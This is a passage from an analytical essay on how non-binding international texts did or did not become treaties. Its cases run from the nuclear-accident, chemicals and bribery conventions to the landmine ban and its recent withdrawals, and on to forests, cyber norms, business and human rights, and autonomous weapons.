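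Western Europe moved much faster. In November 1950, less than two years after the UN adopted the Universal Declaration, a dozen governments signed the European Convention on Human Rights, which cites the Declaration and turned part of it into rights that a court could later enforce. The obvious reasons for the difference in speed lie in the two groups of states. The Europeans were few, had similar political systems, and feared both a return of fascism and the spread of communism. At the UN, governments that disagreed about what rights were had to find common wording.

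The declaration gave both sets of negotiators a starting point, and it probably kept the subject on the UN's agenda through years of deadlock. But the commitment to write a treaty came before the declaration, so the covenants are poor evidence that a declaration can create such a commitment.

### Nuclear accidents

In the 1960s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the safe and peaceful use of nuclear energy, considered a treaty on emergency help but gave it up as unattainable. Interest revived after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States then proposed that governments prepare a convention. Agency lawyers write in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) that members saw the benefits of a binding agreement but expected it to take a long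 time. Members therefore chose to write advisory rules that could later serve as the basis for one. Unusually, the people involved stated in advance the theory that soft law can be a first step toward a treaty.

Experts from 31 countries, including both superpowers, met in 1982 to consider how states might help one another. The IAEA's resulting *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984) cover practical matters such as who directs a foreign rescue team and who pays for it. They also state that accepting them does not oblige a state to offer, request or provide help. Guidelines on reporting accidents followed in January 1985.

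Few governments took much notice of the guidance. In *Information exchange and mutual emergency assistance*, Collins, Emmerson and Phuong (1986), who all worked at the IAEA, described a common attitude that such guidance was good to have but would probably never be needed. As a result, it tended to sit unused.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The reporting guidelines failed this first serious test. The Soviet government had helped draft them, but it waited nearly three days to disclose the accident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

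The guidelines were much more useful as a draft for treaties. Collins and colleagues record that on 21 May the IAEA's board asked for two treaties that took the guidelines into account. Government experts met from 21 July to 8 August, and a special conference adopted the texts on 26 September, five months after the explosion. Fifty countries signed immediately. When reporters asked Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, what difference the reporting treaty would have made in April, he answered that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

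The difference was smaller than Blix's answer implied. Norbert Pelzer, a German specialist in nuclear law who contributed to the volume by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, says the treaty creates obligations "for the willing only". He points out that the duty to report applies only if radiation may cross a border and matter for another country's safety, and the state that had the accident decides whether those conditions are met. After Chernobyl, the Soviet government maintained that the release did other countries no harm. Pelzer thinks it would probably have kept quiet even if the treaty had been in force, and would have been within its rights.

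Negotiators weakened the assistance treaty. A working draft required a state asked for help to use its "best endeavours" to provide it, but the final version requires the state only to decide promptly whether it can. Delegates also put off a Dutch proposal to report every accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, and they left out accidents with nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-armed states instead pledged voluntarily to disclose weapons accidents that seemed likely to affect a neighbour, which returned that part of the agreement to soft law.

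After Chernobyl, some kind of treaty was almost certain. Governments that wanted to keep building reactors had to restore public confidence, and a reporting duty was an easy way to start. The guidelines explain why the treaty came so quickly. It is less clear that the board was wise to choose guidelines in 1982. Had it started on a treaty then, as three governments asked, a binding duty might have been in place when the reactor exploded. But if Pelzer is right about how such duties work, it might not have made Moscow report the accident.

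### Hazardous chemicals

In the 1980s companies could export pesticides that their own governments had banned, and officials in the importing country often did not know. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a voluntary code on pesticides in 1985, a year after a leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) issued guidelines on trade in chemicals in 1987. Campaigners wanted both documents to include "prior informed consent", meaning that no one ships a listed chemical to a country that has not agreed to receive it. The chemical industry opposed this even in a voluntary code, but the two agencies added it in 1989.

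For each chemical listed under the procedure, experts write a document describing its hazards and other countries' restrictions on it. Each importing government then decides whether to accept the chemical, accept it with conditions or refuse it. The secretariat circulates these decisions every six months, and exporting countries are supposed to make sure their companies follow them.

By the time treaty talks began in March 1996, officials had been running this system for several years. An expert group had assessed candidates and put 27 chemicals on the list. The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro had called for a binding version by 2000, and governments finished two years early. They carried over all 27 chemicals, according to an FAO guide to the treaty. They also kept the procedure going as a voluntary one until the treaty took effect in 2004. In the interim, more than 170 countries named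 authorities to operate it, according to the Rotterdam Convention's history of the talks.

Of the five cases, this one best supports the idea that soft law prepares the way for hard law by letting people practise. Negotiators could make an existing routine compulsory, and after years of experience with it they did not have to guess what consent would cost or whether customs officials in poor countries could cope with it.

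However, the industry changed sides because it feared export bans, not because of practice with the voluntary procedure. The political scientist Peter Hough argues that its support in the early 1990s settled the case for a binding rule. In 1991 and 1992 the US Congress debated a bill to prohibit some pesticide exports outright, and companies preferred a duty to ask permission. Without the voluntary procedure, that pressure might well have produced a patchwork of national export bans and no treaty. In this case the non-binding text probably did affect the outcome, by offering a tested alternative when opponents needed one.

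The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. Adding chemicals to the list has also been difficult because it requires consensus. Down To Earth's *Rotterdam Convention deadlocked on chlorpyrifos as countries resist transparency* (2025) reported that some governments resisted listing chlorpyrifos in May 2025. Listing the pesticide, which can damage children's nervous systems, would only have required exporters to get consent and would not have banned it.

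### Foreign bribery

The history of the bribery treaty begins with a binding law in one country, the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. Congress passed it after scandals in the 1970s over payments by American companies abroad. It was the first law anywhere to ban the bribery of foreign officials, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016), though prosecutors seldom used it in its first two decades. Elsewhere, bribery was an ordinary business cost. Many countries even let companies deduct bribes from their taxes, according to the OECD's *Taking bribery out of business*.

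American exporters complained that they were losing contracts to competitors who could still pay bribes. The United States first sought a treaty through the United Nations, where a committee produced a draft in 1979 that the General Assembly never acted on. In 1988 Congress told the president to seek an agreement through the OECD instead, which included most of the large exporting countries and had far fewer members to persuade than the UN.

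Other governments had a good reason to refuse. Suppose French and German companies are competing for a contract to build a power station, and the minister who awards it expects a bribe. If France alone bans bribery, the German company wins. Each government does best if only its rivals ban bribery, though all might gain if nobody paid bribes. A voluntary promise is of limited help because every government will suspect the others of cheating.

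The OECD nevertheless began with voluntary promises. In May 1994 its members adopted a recommendation to deter and combat foreign bribery. A second, in April 1996, dealt with tax deductions for bribes, and a third, in May 1997, called on members to criminalise foreign bribery promptly. The Swiss lawyer Mark Pieth, who chaired the OECD's working group on bribery, thought the early years of this work had a catalytic effect. In a text on the website of the Organization of American States (OAS), he credits it with building confidence that corruption was not inevitable, after which other organisations took up the subject.

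France and Germany insisted on a treaty, arguing that they could not ask their companies to give up bribery unless competitors were legally bound to do the same. American officials wanted national laws quickly and suspected that the demand was a delaying tactic, since treaties can take a decade to negotiate. The two sides compromised on a treaty with tight deadlines. Negotiators from 33 countries agreed on the text in November 1997, and ministers signed it in December. The Los Angeles Times' *29 Countries Commit to Pact Against Bribery* described the American effort behind it as a "bruising diplomatic campaign" over three administrations.

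In *Values and Interests*, Abbott and Snidal (2002) argue that neither moral conviction nor self-interest alone can explain how international rules against corruption became law. In the campaign against bribery, exporters wanted a fair chance at contracts, while anti-corruption groups thought bribery was wrong no matter who won them. European governments found it awkward to defend bribery in public, especially after corruption scandals at home in the early 1990s.

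It is hard to judge whether the recommendations were necessary. American pressure came before them and continued throughout, so it could have caused both the recommendations and the treaty. But the United States had sought a treaty directly in the 1970s and failed, then got one three and a half years after the first recommendation. The recommendations broke the problem into smaller concessions, and the working group gave officials from rival exporting countries a place to check one another. According to the OECD, that group still monitors enforcement by the treaty's 44 members. The Cold War had also ended by then, which made western governments less tolerant of corrupt allies, so the contrast with 1979 is only suggestive evidence that the recommendations mattered.

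Even the United States, the sponsor, wavered in its commitment. In February 2025 Donald Trump ordered a pause in enforcement of the 1977 Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, repeating the old complaint that it put American companies at a disadvantage. Prosecutors resumed enforcement that June under narrower guidelines.

### The conditions that recur

The fastest cases had a powerful sponsor that stood to gain from a common rule. The bribery campaign is a clear example, because American companies were already bound by a US law against bribery abroad, and a treaty would add little to their costs but a great deal to their competitors'. In space, each superpower wanted to stop the other from claiming territory. The human rights covenants had no such sponsor after the United States withdrew its support, and they took the longest. The chemicals convention is a partial exception. UN agencies and importing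 countries did most of the work, but agreement became much easier to reach once a powerful industry came to prefer a common rule to the alternatives.

Reciprocity helps explain why sponsors gain. A ban on bribery benefits each country more when its competitors obey it, and a country benefits from promises to report accidents only if its neighbours make them too. Human rights treaties offer little reciprocity. A government that does not torture prisoners is no worse off when another does, and it has little to offer or withhold under the treaty itself. This is one reason monitors and linkage mattered so much in the Soviet bloc.

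Prior practice seems to affect the quality of a treaty more than its speed. Officials had the most experience with the chemicals procedure, and although that treaty still took nine years, governments could start operating it immediately. There was little prior practice on nuclear accidents beyond some agreements between neighbouring European countries, and the treaties on them came quickly but had many gaps.

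Shocks lead to treaties less reliably than the Chernobyl case suggests. The Second World War, Bhopal and the American bribery scandals were each followed first by a declaration, a voluntary code or a national law. The treaties came 13 to 20 years after those first responses, when alarm had faded or changed its form. Governments agreed on the space treaty without any disaster to prompt them. Chernobyl was unusual because governments had already negotiated a text and could adopt it at little expense. Without a draft, the alarm after a shock may fade before diplomats have agreed on definitions.

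All five treaties came out of standing forums with a secretariat, regular meetings and people whose job was to keep the subject on the agenda. But so did nearly every non-binding text, including those that never led to a treaty, so having such a forum can hardly explain why these five succeeded. The choice of forum may matter more. Efforts to agree a bribery treaty stalled at the UN and succeeded at the OECD, and Western European states turned human rights commitments into a treaty 16 years before the UN did. In both cases, the smaller body included the states that mattered most for its purpose and fewer that wanted to block the treaty.

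In these cases, governments mostly made commitments binding when compliance was easy, and they tended to weaken more burdensome proposals first, as they did with assistance after nuclear accidents. Human rights treaties demanded a lot, but a government could ratify them and carry on much as before. Bribery was the hardest case, because the treaty required governments to stop companies from bribing to win contracts. It needed a sponsor that had spent twenty years trying to bind its rivals to the same rule.

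## The landmine and cluster-munition bans, and the recent withdrawals

Countries signed a treaty banning antipersonnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on them or touches a tripwire, only fourteen months after Canada proposed one, even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. By comparison, the United States pushed for twenty years to get a treaty against foreign bribery. Political scientists often use the landmine ban as their model of a norm cascade. Five states have now left it, so it is also evidence about how cascades reverse.

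### From a campaign to a treaty

Six charities and human rights groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in 1992. Some governments responded with unilateral moratoria. The US Congress suspended exports of the mines in 1992, and France followed in 1993. Belgium went further in 1995 and banned the mines by domestic law.

A treaty was harder, because governments discussed mines under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where every state had to agree. Talks that ended in May 1996 produced only modest new limits. In October, Canada hosted a strategy conference in Ottawa for governments that wanted stricter limits. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), fifty states took part and 24 observed. At the end of the conference, Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited them to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty.

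Three non-binding texts led up to that treaty. At Ottawa, 48 states agreed to a declaration calling for a binding ban as soon as possible, by the count in Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines*. In December 1996, the UN General Assembly voted 157 to none, with ten abstentions, to urge states to "pursue vigorously" such a ban, according to ICRC's *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*. In June 1997, 97 of the 154 states at a conference in Brussels signed a declaration there, according to the official history of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention.

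Austria drafted the treaty. Walkling (1997) reported that 111 states discussed the first draft in Vienna in February and sent it back for redrafting, because many of them opposed the inspection rules and they could not agree how quickly to destroy the mines. Negotiators settled the text in Oslo in September, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States joined the talks late, asked for changes including an exception for the Korean peninsula, and left near the end. The Acronym Institute judged that the controversy over its departure did not change the substance of the text.

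In Ottawa on 3 and 4 December, 122 states signed the treaty. It forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances". They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten. The treaty was due to take effect six months after the fortieth ratification (Arms Control Today's *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty*), and did so in March 1999.

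### Did support tip at a third of states?

Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point in May 1997, when about 60 states supported the ban. The table compares that figure with other counts from the same period. The percentages are shares of the UN's 185 members at the time and are approximate because a few signatories did not belong to the UN.

| Date | What governments had done | States | Share |
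| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 1996 | Agreed to the Ottawa declaration | 48 | 26% |
| December 1996 | Voted for the UN resolution | 157 | 85% |
| May 1997 | Declared support for a ban | 60 | 32% |
| June 1997 | Signed the Brussels declaration | 97 | 52% |
| December 1997 | Signed the treaty | 122 | 66% |

Excluding the UN vote, support grew by 12 states in the seven months to May, by 37 over the next several weeks, and by 25 in the five months after that. The jump occurs roughly where the one-third rule predicts. But the rows count different acts, and a conference that offers governments a declaration to sign will produce a jump by itself.

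The UN vote is hard to fit into the theory. If votes count as support, the norm had passed a third of states long before May 1997, but the vote was not binding. At least 35 of the governments that voted for a binding ban did not sign one a year later. Whether a norm has tipped therefore depends on which kind of support counts, and the theory doesn't specify that.

Two other explanations fit the same numbers. The first is the December 1997 deadline, which Axworthy set when only about a quarter of states supported a ban. Governments inclined to sign had to decide by then, so their decisions would have clustered even if none of them cared what the others did. The second is that Britain and France, the two mine producers whose support Finnemore and Sikkink think may have contributed to the rush, elected new governments in May and June 1997. Britain's Labour Party had promised action against mines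 in its manifesto. The two countries' change of policy owed at least as much to those elections as to the number of states already in favour.

### Shame, praise and great-power opposition

Armies had used mines for more than a century and regarded them as ordinary equipment. Richard Price's *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) explains how campaigners made them disreputable. They publicised the injuries, many of them to farmers and children in places where fighting had ended years before. They also tied the norm against mines to older norms, a technique Price calls grafting. The laws of war already prohibited weapons that harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately, as mines do because anyone who steps on one can set it off.

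Campaigners also reversed the burden of proof by asking governments to show that they needed mines. A 1996 Red Cross study of 26 conflicts concluded that mines had seldom made much difference to the outcome. A defence ministry that disagreed had to say why in public. Even the US government felt obliged to explain why it needed mines in Korea, which Finnemore and Sikkink took as a sign that the norm already existed.

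Price's account explains the governments that felt this pressure better than it explains the early supporters, many of which had no minefields to defend. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that these early supporters wanted to be leaders, and that campaigners won them over by praising supporters more than by shaming laggards. The ICBL kept lists of the governments that publicly supported a ban and the month each first did so. Petrova uses these lists, which go back to August 1994, to measure early support, and concludes that the cascade started sooner than the usual theory holds.

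Petrova also argues that the norm spread partly because great powers opposed it. Their opposition to a total ban let middle-sized countries lead and keep the rule simple. If the United States had led the campaign from the start, Canada and Norway would have earned little credit for following, and the text would probably have contained an exception for Korea.

This is plausible, but the landmine case only partly supports it, because American opposition came late. Bill Clinton was an early champion of a treaty, and the United States and Canada jointly proposed the 1996 UN resolution, which must have made it easier for cautious governments to vote for it. Petrova's other case is the ban on cluster munitions. Both campaigns had great-power opponents and produced treaties, so we cannot tell from them how a similar campaign would have done without such opponents.

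### The cluster-munition convention

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs. Some don't explode on landing but can go off later, like mines. The mine ban inspired the treaty against cluster munitions, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG (2026), and Norway copied Canada's method closely. Consensus talks failed in November 2006, a few months after Israel had fired large numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon. In February 2007 Norway gathered 46 governments in Oslo that promised, in another non-binding declaration, to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. As with the mine ban, the organisers set a deadline when only about a quarter of the world's states supported them. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the text in Dublin. That December, 94 signed it, and it took effect in August 2010.

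The United States did not take part in the negotiations but still influenced them. In February 2008 the Cluster Munition Coalition, the ICBL's counterpart, accused nine governments of trying to weaken the draft so that American forces could keep using cluster munitions. The final text lets members join military operations with non-members that use them. Britain had wanted to keep two of its own types but gave them up during the Dublin conference. In an earlier article, Petrova traced Britain's change from "spoiler" to "champion" of the ban.

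The United States also changed its policy. Three weeks after Dublin, Defense Secretary Robert Gates promised that from 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bombs unexploded. In 2016 the White House blocked a transfer of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia. But the Pentagon dropped the 2018 deadline in 2017, and in 2023 the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine. Russia used them heavily in Syria and then in Ukraine, and China still produces them.

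### What happened to landmines

Members of the mine ban have carried out much of what they promised. Global Rift cites figures from Landmine Monitor, the ICBL's annual survey, showing that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Thirty-two members have cleared every known minefield on their territory. The number of states with land contaminated by antipersonnel mines fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 by 2024.

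Some states outside the treaty also refrained from making or trading antipersonnel mines. As late as June 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) called the norm against the mines "strikingly strong". It knew of no confirmed trade in them since the 1990s, and fewer than a dozen non-members still made them or insisted on the right to do so.

The United States is the best-documented case. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), the United States made no new antipersonnel mines after declining to join the treaty, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid for more humanitarian mine clearance than any other country. It is hard to know how much of this restraint the norm caused, because American forces spent most of those years fighting insurgents far from home, where fixed minefields were of little use.

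American restraint was also easy to undo. Late in 2024 Joe Biden's administration announced that it would supply Ukraine with antipersonnel mines as a "limited exception" to its own policy. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that removes geographical limits on American use and leaves the decision to commanders in the field. It covers "non-persistent" mines, which are designed to stop working after a time but which the treaty also bans. A memo was enough to end the earlier policy of partly following the treaty, though a president would need the Senate's consent to join it.

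Russia showed much less restraint once it was fighting a large war. Ukraine's government says that Russia has used antipersonnel mines extensively since 2014 and on a mass scale since the 2022 invasion. By February 2026, mines and other unexploded weapons may have contaminated about 132,000 square kilometres of Ukraine, more than a fifth of the country. China says it stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in the 1990s, but it has kept a stockpile. It has also voted for the UN's yearly resolution supporting the treaty, though the vote does not oblige it to do anything.

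Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition found new use of mines by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in a dozen countries, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links that total, the highest since 2020, to new use and production. But the total is a poor measure of how strong the norm is now, because 1,602 of the casualties were in Syria, where many people were returning to land mined during a war that had ended.

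### The withdrawals

Lithuania was the first country to leave either treaty. Its parliament voted in July 2024 to quit the cluster-munition convention, citing the threat from Russia, and the exit took effect in March 2025. Later that month, ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. A withdrawal from the mine ban takes effect six months after a state gives formal notice.

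| State | Treaty | Notice | Exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five governments said that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had changed their security. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also planned to start making mines.

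Ukraine is a member of the mine ban but could not leave in the same way, because a country at war may not withdraw until the war is over. In July 2025 it announced instead that it was "suspending" the treaty. There were already signs that Ukraine was using mines, some apparently dropped from drones (UN News, 2025). The other members replied in December that the treaty does not allow suspension. The rule against leaving in wartime was meant to make the ban hold when it mattered most, but it gives a country that fears invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

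At the same December meeting, the members expressed "regret" over the five exits. New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the wording was too weak. Other members acknowledged the departing states' security concerns, so the five faced criticism but little punishment.

As of late November 2026, none of the five states had rejoined, and no sixth had completed a withdrawal. Humanity & Inclusion's *Lebanon joins the Ottawa Treaty* (2026) reported that Lebanon joined on 1 May 2026, bringing the membership to 162. In the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Lebanon joins global anti-landmine treaty reinforcing international norm in challenging times*, treaty officials called this proof that the stigma against landmines "endures and continues to grow". Lebanon joined even though it is not a safe country, which supports the claim that the stigma endures.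 But it is odd to say that the stigma is growing when the treaty had 166 members a year earlier.

As for cluster munitions, Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, reported new threats of procurement and proliferation in August.

### A weak norm, or a changed threat?

Only countries bordering Russia or its ally Belarus left, which fits a changed threat better than a general decay of the norm. If the norm had been weak everywhere, members in several regions would probably have left once a few had gone, and offered few excuses. The countries that left gave notice, waited the required six months and explained themselves at length, which suggests that they still thought breaking with the norm needed a justification. The governments did influence one another, since four of them announced their plans together, but that influence has not spread beyond the region.

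Threat alone doesn't explain which states left, because early champions had more to lose by leaving than late joiners did. Norway belongs to NATO and borders Russia, yet it stayed in. Its border with Russia is short and remote, which makes mines less valuable to it. But it had also hosted the final talks on the mine ban, started the process that led to the cluster-munition convention, and built part of its diplomatic reputation on the two treaties. The five states that left all joined the mine ban between 2003 and 2012, well after the rush of 1997.

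The war also damaged an argument the campaign had relied on. In the 1990s campaigners could argue that mines were cruel and had little military use, so a government could give them up without feeling less safe. After 2022 officials in countries near Russia watched minefields slow Ukrainian attacks, and Ukraine's foreign ministry complained that Russia's use of mines gave it an "asymmetric advantage". Some delegations in Geneva still denied that mines had any military value. But Price's reversed burden of proof works only while governments have no good justification for using mines, and the five now had one that several of their allies accepted.

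The norm may still have been weaker than the treaty's wide membership suggested. Most members faced no likely invasion and had little use for mines, so their compliance over 25 years is weak evidence of what they would do under threat. The treaty forbids mines under any circumstances, and Russia's neighbours were among the few members for which complying had become a security risk. Five of them left, and Ukraine, which was under attack, used mines while still bound by the ban.

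### When the most powerful users stay out

Leaving out the great powers let negotiators quickly finish a simple ban with no exceptions. Many of the ban's benefits did not depend on Russia or the United States. When Croatia clears a minefield, its farmers can use the land whatever Russia does, and destroying a stockpile removes the risk that it will leak to an armed group.

Defence against an invader is different, because a country's need for mines depends partly on the weapons its enemy will use. Russia had not joined the treaty, so its neighbours could not accuse it of breaking the ban or offer to disarm in step with it. Finnemore and Sikkink observed in 1998 that the norm had cascaded even though the United States refused to join. Many states had indeed adopted it, but the critical state in eastern Europe was Russia.

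## Case histories of norms that stayed non-binding

Campaigners against landmines got their treaty by leaving a forum in which any government could block it. Governments that wanted binding rules on forests, state conduct in cyberspace, business and human rights, and autonomous weapons have mostly stayed in UN bodies alongside their opponents. They have not got the treaty they wanted on any of these subjects, although the non-binding texts are between seven and 34 years old. France, Germany and the European Union passed their own laws on business and human rights instead, and the EU has already cut back its law.

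### Forests

The UN's *Non-legally binding authoritative statement of principles for a global consensus* (1992), which diplomats usually call the Forest Principles, was the forest text that governments took to the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Rich countries had wanted a convention, but the G77, a group of developing countries at the UN, resisted under the leadership of Malaysia and India. According to Humphreys (1994), tropical countries sought money and technology in return for accepting some conservation measures.

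According to India Environment Portal's *Forests of global contention*, negotiators gave up on a forest convention in March 1991, more than a year before the Rio summit, and agreed to write only a non-binding statement. Many developing countries distrusted even that as soft law that the North could use. Their suspicion had some basis, because the Swedish chairman, Bo Kjellén, added a last-minute paragraph to Agenda 21, the summit's action plan, calling for efforts to "negotiate an appropriate legal instrument" on forests. Those words reached Rio in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and delegates replaced them with a promise to consider whether further international arrangements were needed.

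Down To Earth's *Controversy dogged the issue of a forest convention* judged India and Malaysia the winners at Rio. The dispute then turned to the role of a new UN commission, which would "facilitate" implementation of the principles under the Rio text but "monitor" it under a later draft. *Sneaky bids to revive forest convention*, an Indian report, objected that the change would allow the North to do the monitoring.

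Some countries later switched sides. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental talks, recorded that a UN panel could not agree in 1997 on whether to start negotiating a convention. At a UN special session that year, India's environment minister said, "We do not need a forest convention." But Malaysia and Indonesia now wanted one, according to Down To Earth's *High drama*, and the United States had lost interest. In 1992 an American official had told the Los Angeles Times that his side was disappointed by the weak text (*Earth Summit's Forest Treaty Is Pruned Back*). Timber exporters such as Malaysia faced boycotts of tropical wood in the 1990s and may have hoped that a convention would protect their sales. If so, the supporters in 1997 wanted a different treaty from those in 1992, which would explain why winning over a leading opponent brought agreement no closer.

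Governments kept negotiating. They created the UN Forum on Forests in 2000 and adopted another non-binding text in 2007, which they renamed the UN Forest Instrument in 2015. The new name omits the words "non-legally binding", but the text is still not binding. According to the secretariat's latest figures, reported in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–15 May 2026* (2026), the world's forest area shrank by 40 million hectares in ten years, and sustainable forest management received $84 billion in 2023, against an estimated need of $300 billion a year. Countries had improved their forest laws and monitoring, but weak enforcement and illegal logging undermined the gains. Some binding rules have come from importers instead. In 2023 the EU adopted a ban on selling several products from recently deforested land, but it has repeatedly postponed the start date.

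The forest talks lacked the reciprocity that helped the bribery convention. A country that leaves a forest standing bears most of the cost but shares much of the benefit with everyone else. A rich government could have offset that cost, but none offered enough to satisfy the countries with the forests.

### State conduct in cyberspace

In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in computer networks. Under one norm, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids, in breach of international law. Under others, they should help victims of serious attacks and encourage people to report software flaws responsibly. On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly called on its members to follow the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about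 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which western governments blamed on Russia, spread from Ukraine and disrupted shipping firms, factories and hospitals around the world. Three years after all UN members endorsed the eleven norms in 2021, American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had gained access to American power, water and transport systems to prepare for a possible conflict. Russia and China deny such accusations.

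Russia is also the main advocate of a treaty. The United States and its allies have refused to negotiate one, arguing that international law already applies to cyberspace and that nobody could verify compliance with new rules. They also suspect Moscow of wanting legal cover for controlling what people read online. Powerful sponsors helped several earlier texts become binding, but other states believed those sponsors would follow the rules they proposed. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a treaty on cybercrime. It covers criminal offences and police cooperation, so there is still no dedicated treaty on states' own cyber operations.

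Eleven years of non-binding UN cybersecurity norms have produced a permanent forum. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* describes the forum, which governments agreed to in July 2025, with yearly plenary sessions, two specialised groups and a review conference every five years. Governments also use the norms to justify public accusations. When Albania broke off relations with Iran in 2022 over a cyberattack on its government systems, the White House cited the norm against damaging critical infrastructure. Such accusations make an attack more embarrassing for the attacker, but there is little sign that they have deterred the states with the most active hackers.

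Cyber norms mainly lack a way to check compliance. The target of a cyberattack may need months to work out who was responsible, and may not want to reveal how it found out. Under the voluntary procedure for hazardous chemicals, by contrast, a customs officer could compare a shipment with a list.

### Business and human rights

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights followed a failed attempt to place human rights duties directly on companies. In 2003 a UN expert body approved draft rules that would have done so. Business groups and many governments objected, and in 2004 the UN Commission on Human Rights declared that the draft had no legal standing. The UN then appointed John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, to find common ground. He set the draft aside and wrote principles that created no new legal obligations. The Human Rights Council endorsed them without a vote in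 June 2011.

Their main practical idea is human rights due diligence. A clothing company, for example, should look for abuses in its own operations and among its suppliers, act on what it finds, and report what it has done.

In June 2014 Ecuador and South Africa persuaded the Human Rights Council to start work on a treaty, by 20 votes to 14 with 13 abstentions. The United States and the EU states on the Council voted against, arguing that treaty talks would distract governments from carrying out the Guiding Principles. By October 2025 the working group on the treaty had held eleven yearly sessions without agreeing on a text. The treaty's sponsors are mostly countries where multinational companies operate, and they can already regulate those operations by domestic law. They need access to courts in the companies' home countries, but those countries have been the most reluctant to negotiate.

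The same principles fared better in national parliaments. In 2017, France passed a law that requires its largest companies to publish and carry out a plan for preventing abuses, including those by their suppliers. The law followed the 2013 collapse of Rana Plaza, a garment factory building in Bangladesh, which killed more than 1,100 people.

In 2016 the German government adopted a plan to implement the Guiding Principles, with a target that at least half of German companies with more than 500 employees should be practising due diligence by 2020. If they fell short, it would consider legislation. The next coalition government promised a law if voluntary action failed. In 2020 an official survey found that fewer than one in five companies met the standard. Parliament passed a law the following year, and it took effect in 2023.

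An EU directive followed in 2024, thirteen years after the Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles. It would have covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million, but the EU reopened it before any company had to comply. In December 2025, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to raise the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, drop a common rule on companies' liability to victims, and postpone the start to 2029.

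In May 2025 the leaders of France and Germany both called for the EU to scrap the directive altogether, even though companies in both countries were already subject to national laws and stood to gain if their European competitors had to follow similar ones. American exporters in that position spent twenty years seeking a treaty against bribery. But the French and German leaders worried more about competition from the United States and China, which an EU directive would affect much less. Business groups could also push to weaken the laws at home, which was easier than binding their rivals.

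### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments began discussing them in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where the mine talks had failed. In November 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles (CCW, *Final report*, 2019). One is that the laws of war apply fully to such weapons. Another is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The last is that the CCW is an appropriate framework for dealing with them.

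Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, reviewed the principles one by one in *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) and found little new. No government had argued that the laws of war did not apply. Moyes noted that the principles were meant to guide further talks, not conclude them. France and Germany nevertheless attached them to a political declaration. Moyes thought this let the two governments argue that they had kept an earlier promise to work for such a declaration.

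If the principles relieved pressure on anyone, they did so only briefly. In 2021 the CCW's expert group considered options ranging from a treaty to no further action, but Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the group could not agree on conclusions. Switzerland (2021) told the CCW, on behalf of 16 states including Germany, that the outcome "disappointed us deeply". Switzerland also asked governments not to abuse the consensus rule to protect their positions.

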